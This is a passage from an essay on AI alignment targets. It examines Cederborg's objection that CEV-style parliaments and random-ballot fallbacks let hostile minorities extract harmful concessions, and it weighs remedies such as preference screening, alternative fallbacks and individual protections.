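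But an AI that models idealized people might be able to hide from its models how it counts their votes. In the parliamentary version of CEV, a delegate for each extrapolated human negotiates and votes on what the AI will do, again as if a lottery would decide the outcome.

### What a few hostile people could extract

Cederborg (2023) argues in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that this would give enormous power to people who want others to suffer. Suppose a tiny group of fanatics regards everyone else as heretics and sincerely wants the AI to hurt them as much as possible. Because the delegates act as if a lottery will decide, they treat even a few votes for the maximum punishment as carrying some risk of it. The heretics' delegates can remove that risk only by offering something the fanatics prefer to a small chance of the maximum punishment. So they agree to vote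 for a lesser punishment, which can still be horrific if the AI could think of something far worse.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note in 2023 and gave a numerical version. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that the other 99% would all choose heaven. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing at all is worth 0, the lottery is worth

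0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to each of the 99%. They would give up everything to avoid it, so the 1% could demand that the AI use all its resources as they wished. Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to start negotiations from a random dictatorship. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

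The result depends heavily on how bad hell can be. If one person in 8 billion were hostile, the lottery would have negative expected value for the others only if hell were about 8 billion times as bad as heaven is good. Cederborg thinks a clever enough AI could always devise something far worse than any given punishment, but it isn't obvious that suffering can outweigh happiness without limit.

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, a theory can't gain influence just by treating every decision as high-stakes, which they count as an advantage. That is more plausible for moral theories than for people. Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that it would be surprising if one of the theories a person found plausible required hurting another theory. But among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others. A reviewer of Cederborg's earlier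 post suggests that the problem could arise even among five people choosing between cake and spanking, if one of them is a sadist.

### Hostile ballots on a short menu

In Cederborg's thought experiment, delegates can vote for any successor AI, but a hostile participant in a consultation can only name a procedure on the menu. Suppose the menu is S, G and F, and participant 5 wants to hurt the other four. No procedure is bad for all of them, since S is the favourite of participants 1 and 2 and F is the favourite of participants 3 and 4. If participant 5 names F, participants 1 and 2 fall from 0.56 to 0.4, but participants 3 and 4 rise from 0.56 to 0.6.

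The danger is greater if the menu contains a procedure that nearly everyone expects to be terrible. Suppose one of 100 participants is hostile and names that procedure, while the other 99 share a favourite worth 1 to each of them. As before, getting nothing is worth 0.

| Value of the worst procedure to the 99 | Value of the random ballot to them | Most that each would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
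| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −10 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| −100 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | 10.01 |

A short menu also limits what the 99 can offer. They could offer money or favours, but they can't vote for a lesser punishment unless some procedure on the menu would produce one. If they can't make a deal, they face a 1% chance of the worst procedure, because the designers actually run the lottery. Under a random dictatorship each person's share is fixed in advance, so the designers can't reduce it after seeing a hostile ballot.

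People who are not hostile could make the same threat. Among a million participants, someone who carries it out by naming a terrible procedure instead of their favourite loses only a millionth of the difference in value between the two. Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail among his delegates but had not fully worked out how, according to a comment quoted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. Secret ballots would help because nobody could check whether a participant had carried out a threat, but they would also make promises impossible to check. Heitzig and Simmons's two-ballot rule works with secret ballots, but a hostile participant could block the consensus and bring back the lottery.

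Even with a limited menu of procedures, the AI still has to combine everyone's idealized values, including those of the fanatics. If it does so through a parliament with a lottery as its fallback, Cederborg's objection applies in full, whichever procedure wins the vote. Some procedures may remove more hatred than others. F would remove hatred based on a false rumour, but it might not affect someone who thinks heretics deserve to suffer. S or G might change that person's mind, but Cederborg's argument holds even if only a few people remain unmoved.

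### Remedies and what they cost

Cederborg's remedy is for the AI to ignore any preference about a particular person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics can then no longer threaten the heretics with the maximum punishment, so the heretics have no reason to agree to a lesser one.

The designers would have to decide which preferences are about Steve. A wish to lock up a violent man is about him, but it is also about his neighbours' safety. A fanatic might sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul and call this concern for his well-being. The fanatics could also ask the AI to create new people and torture them, which might not count as a preference about anyone alive today. And the designers couldn't apply the rule to a ballot marked only "F", because they couldn't tell from it why the participant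 chose F, so they would have to build the rule into the procedures instead.

Another remedy is to remove dangerous procedures from the menu, although this gives power to whoever decides what is dangerous. Heitzig and Simmons suggest that the fallback lottery could exclude options with very little support. If the designers excluded every procedure named by fewer than 5% of participants, a hostile 1% could no longer get a terrible procedure into the draw by themselves, though a hostile 5% still could. But people whose sincere favourite seemed likely to fall short would have a reason to name something else, so the rule would not be strategyproof.

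The strictest screen would allow only options that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Cederborg argues that with billions of people no option would pass, because whatever a powerful AI did, even if it did nothing, someone would be worse off. That conclusion depends on the starting point used for comparison. If the starting point is the random ballot's lottery, G passes, because it makes all five participants better off. But G would fail if even one participant valued S at 1 and everything else at 0, because that person would prefer the lottery, and among billions of people there would probably be somebody like that.

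#### Changing the fallback

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* why the fallback matters so much. An agreement has to be at least as good as the fallback for every party, and a party with little to gain from an agreement is in a stronger bargaining position. They consider two fallbacks for bargaining between moral theories besides the random dictator's lottery. One gives each party the worst result available to it, and the other is something outside the negotiation, such as doing nothing.

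The first alternative would not necessarily help. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that if two parties bargain over two options and the lotteries between them, starting from their worst results, a standard solution gives the same lottery as a random dictator. If a party with 99% of the weight wants heaven and a party with 1% wants hell, the result is a 1% chance of hell.

Doing nothing is a safer fallback, because nobody has to accept a deal that is worse for them than having no AI. But if everyone has to agree, one hostile person can still demand nearly all the benefits of the AI. People who are content with the status quo can also block every proposal, which is why Heitzig and Simmons object to fallbacks that favour it. And if the designers build nothing, somebody else may build an AI without consulting anyone.

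Majority rule would stop tiny groups with extreme wishes from threatening everyone else, as they can under a random ballot, but it would leave minorities unprotected. Cederborg imagines that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Under any rule that always selects the majority winner, as maximal lotteries do, the AI would do this, however little the majority cared. With a random ballot as the fallback, the majority would face a 49% chance of losing and would probably drop such a trivial wish in return for a better deal.

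### Whether every AI that serves a group has this problem

Cederborg argues in a 2025 post that the problem also arises outside majorities and parliaments. Another proposal is to rescale everyone's utilities so that they have the same variance, add them up, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose Bob values one option at 1 and all the others at 0. With N options, his variance is about 1/N, and rescaling it to 1 makes his favourite worth about √N more than any other option. After the same rescaling, someone whose utilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 has a gap of about 3.5 between their best and worst options. With more than about 8 × 10²⁰ options, Bob can outweigh 8 billion such people, even if his favourite is the worst option for all of them.

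Bob has no such advantage on a menu of three procedures, because his power comes from the huge number of things an AI could do. If he values the procedures at 1, 0 and 0, the gap between his best and worst after rescaling is about 2.1, while someone who values them at 1, 0.5 and 0 has a gap of about 2.4. Bob's advantage could still matter if a procedure on the menu combined people's idealized values in this way.

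Cederborg concludes that the problem is building an AI to do what a group wants. Among billions of people, Steve has almost no influence over the AI's goals for him, and a clever AI would find ways to achieve them. Cederborg considers such influence necessary for a safe design and incompatible with serving a group. Suppose Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it, while everyone else wants the AI to change him into someone who doesn't. They agree about everything else, all feel equally strongly, and have no views about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives him influence over its goals for him will leave him alone.

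The example shows that the two aims can conflict, but it relies on people who don't value autonomy. Real groups often want individuals to have rights, and an AI that served such a group might leave Dave alone. Steve's lack of influence also doesn't show that the AI would probably harm him. The risk to him depends on how many people wish him well, how many wish him harm, and how the AI weighs their wishes. Cederborg's examples show only that some ways of weighing them are dangerous.

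Some people doubt that anyone will build an AI like this. The reviewer of the 2023 post doesn't expect a real superintelligence's goals to be nearly as clean as those in the thought experiment. Developers may also prefer an AI that simply follows their instructions. Yudkowsky himself thinks CEV is too difficult for a first attempt and would start with a more limited AI. Cederborg replies that such an AI might not give its owners much time before they had to decide what to build next, so people should look for flaws in these proposals now.

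Designers could also let a group decide within limits that protect individuals. Cederborg would no longer call the result an AI that does what a group wants, but the designers could still consult people about everything else. They would have to build the protections into every procedure they offer, because participants can't add them by choosing among procedures that lack them.
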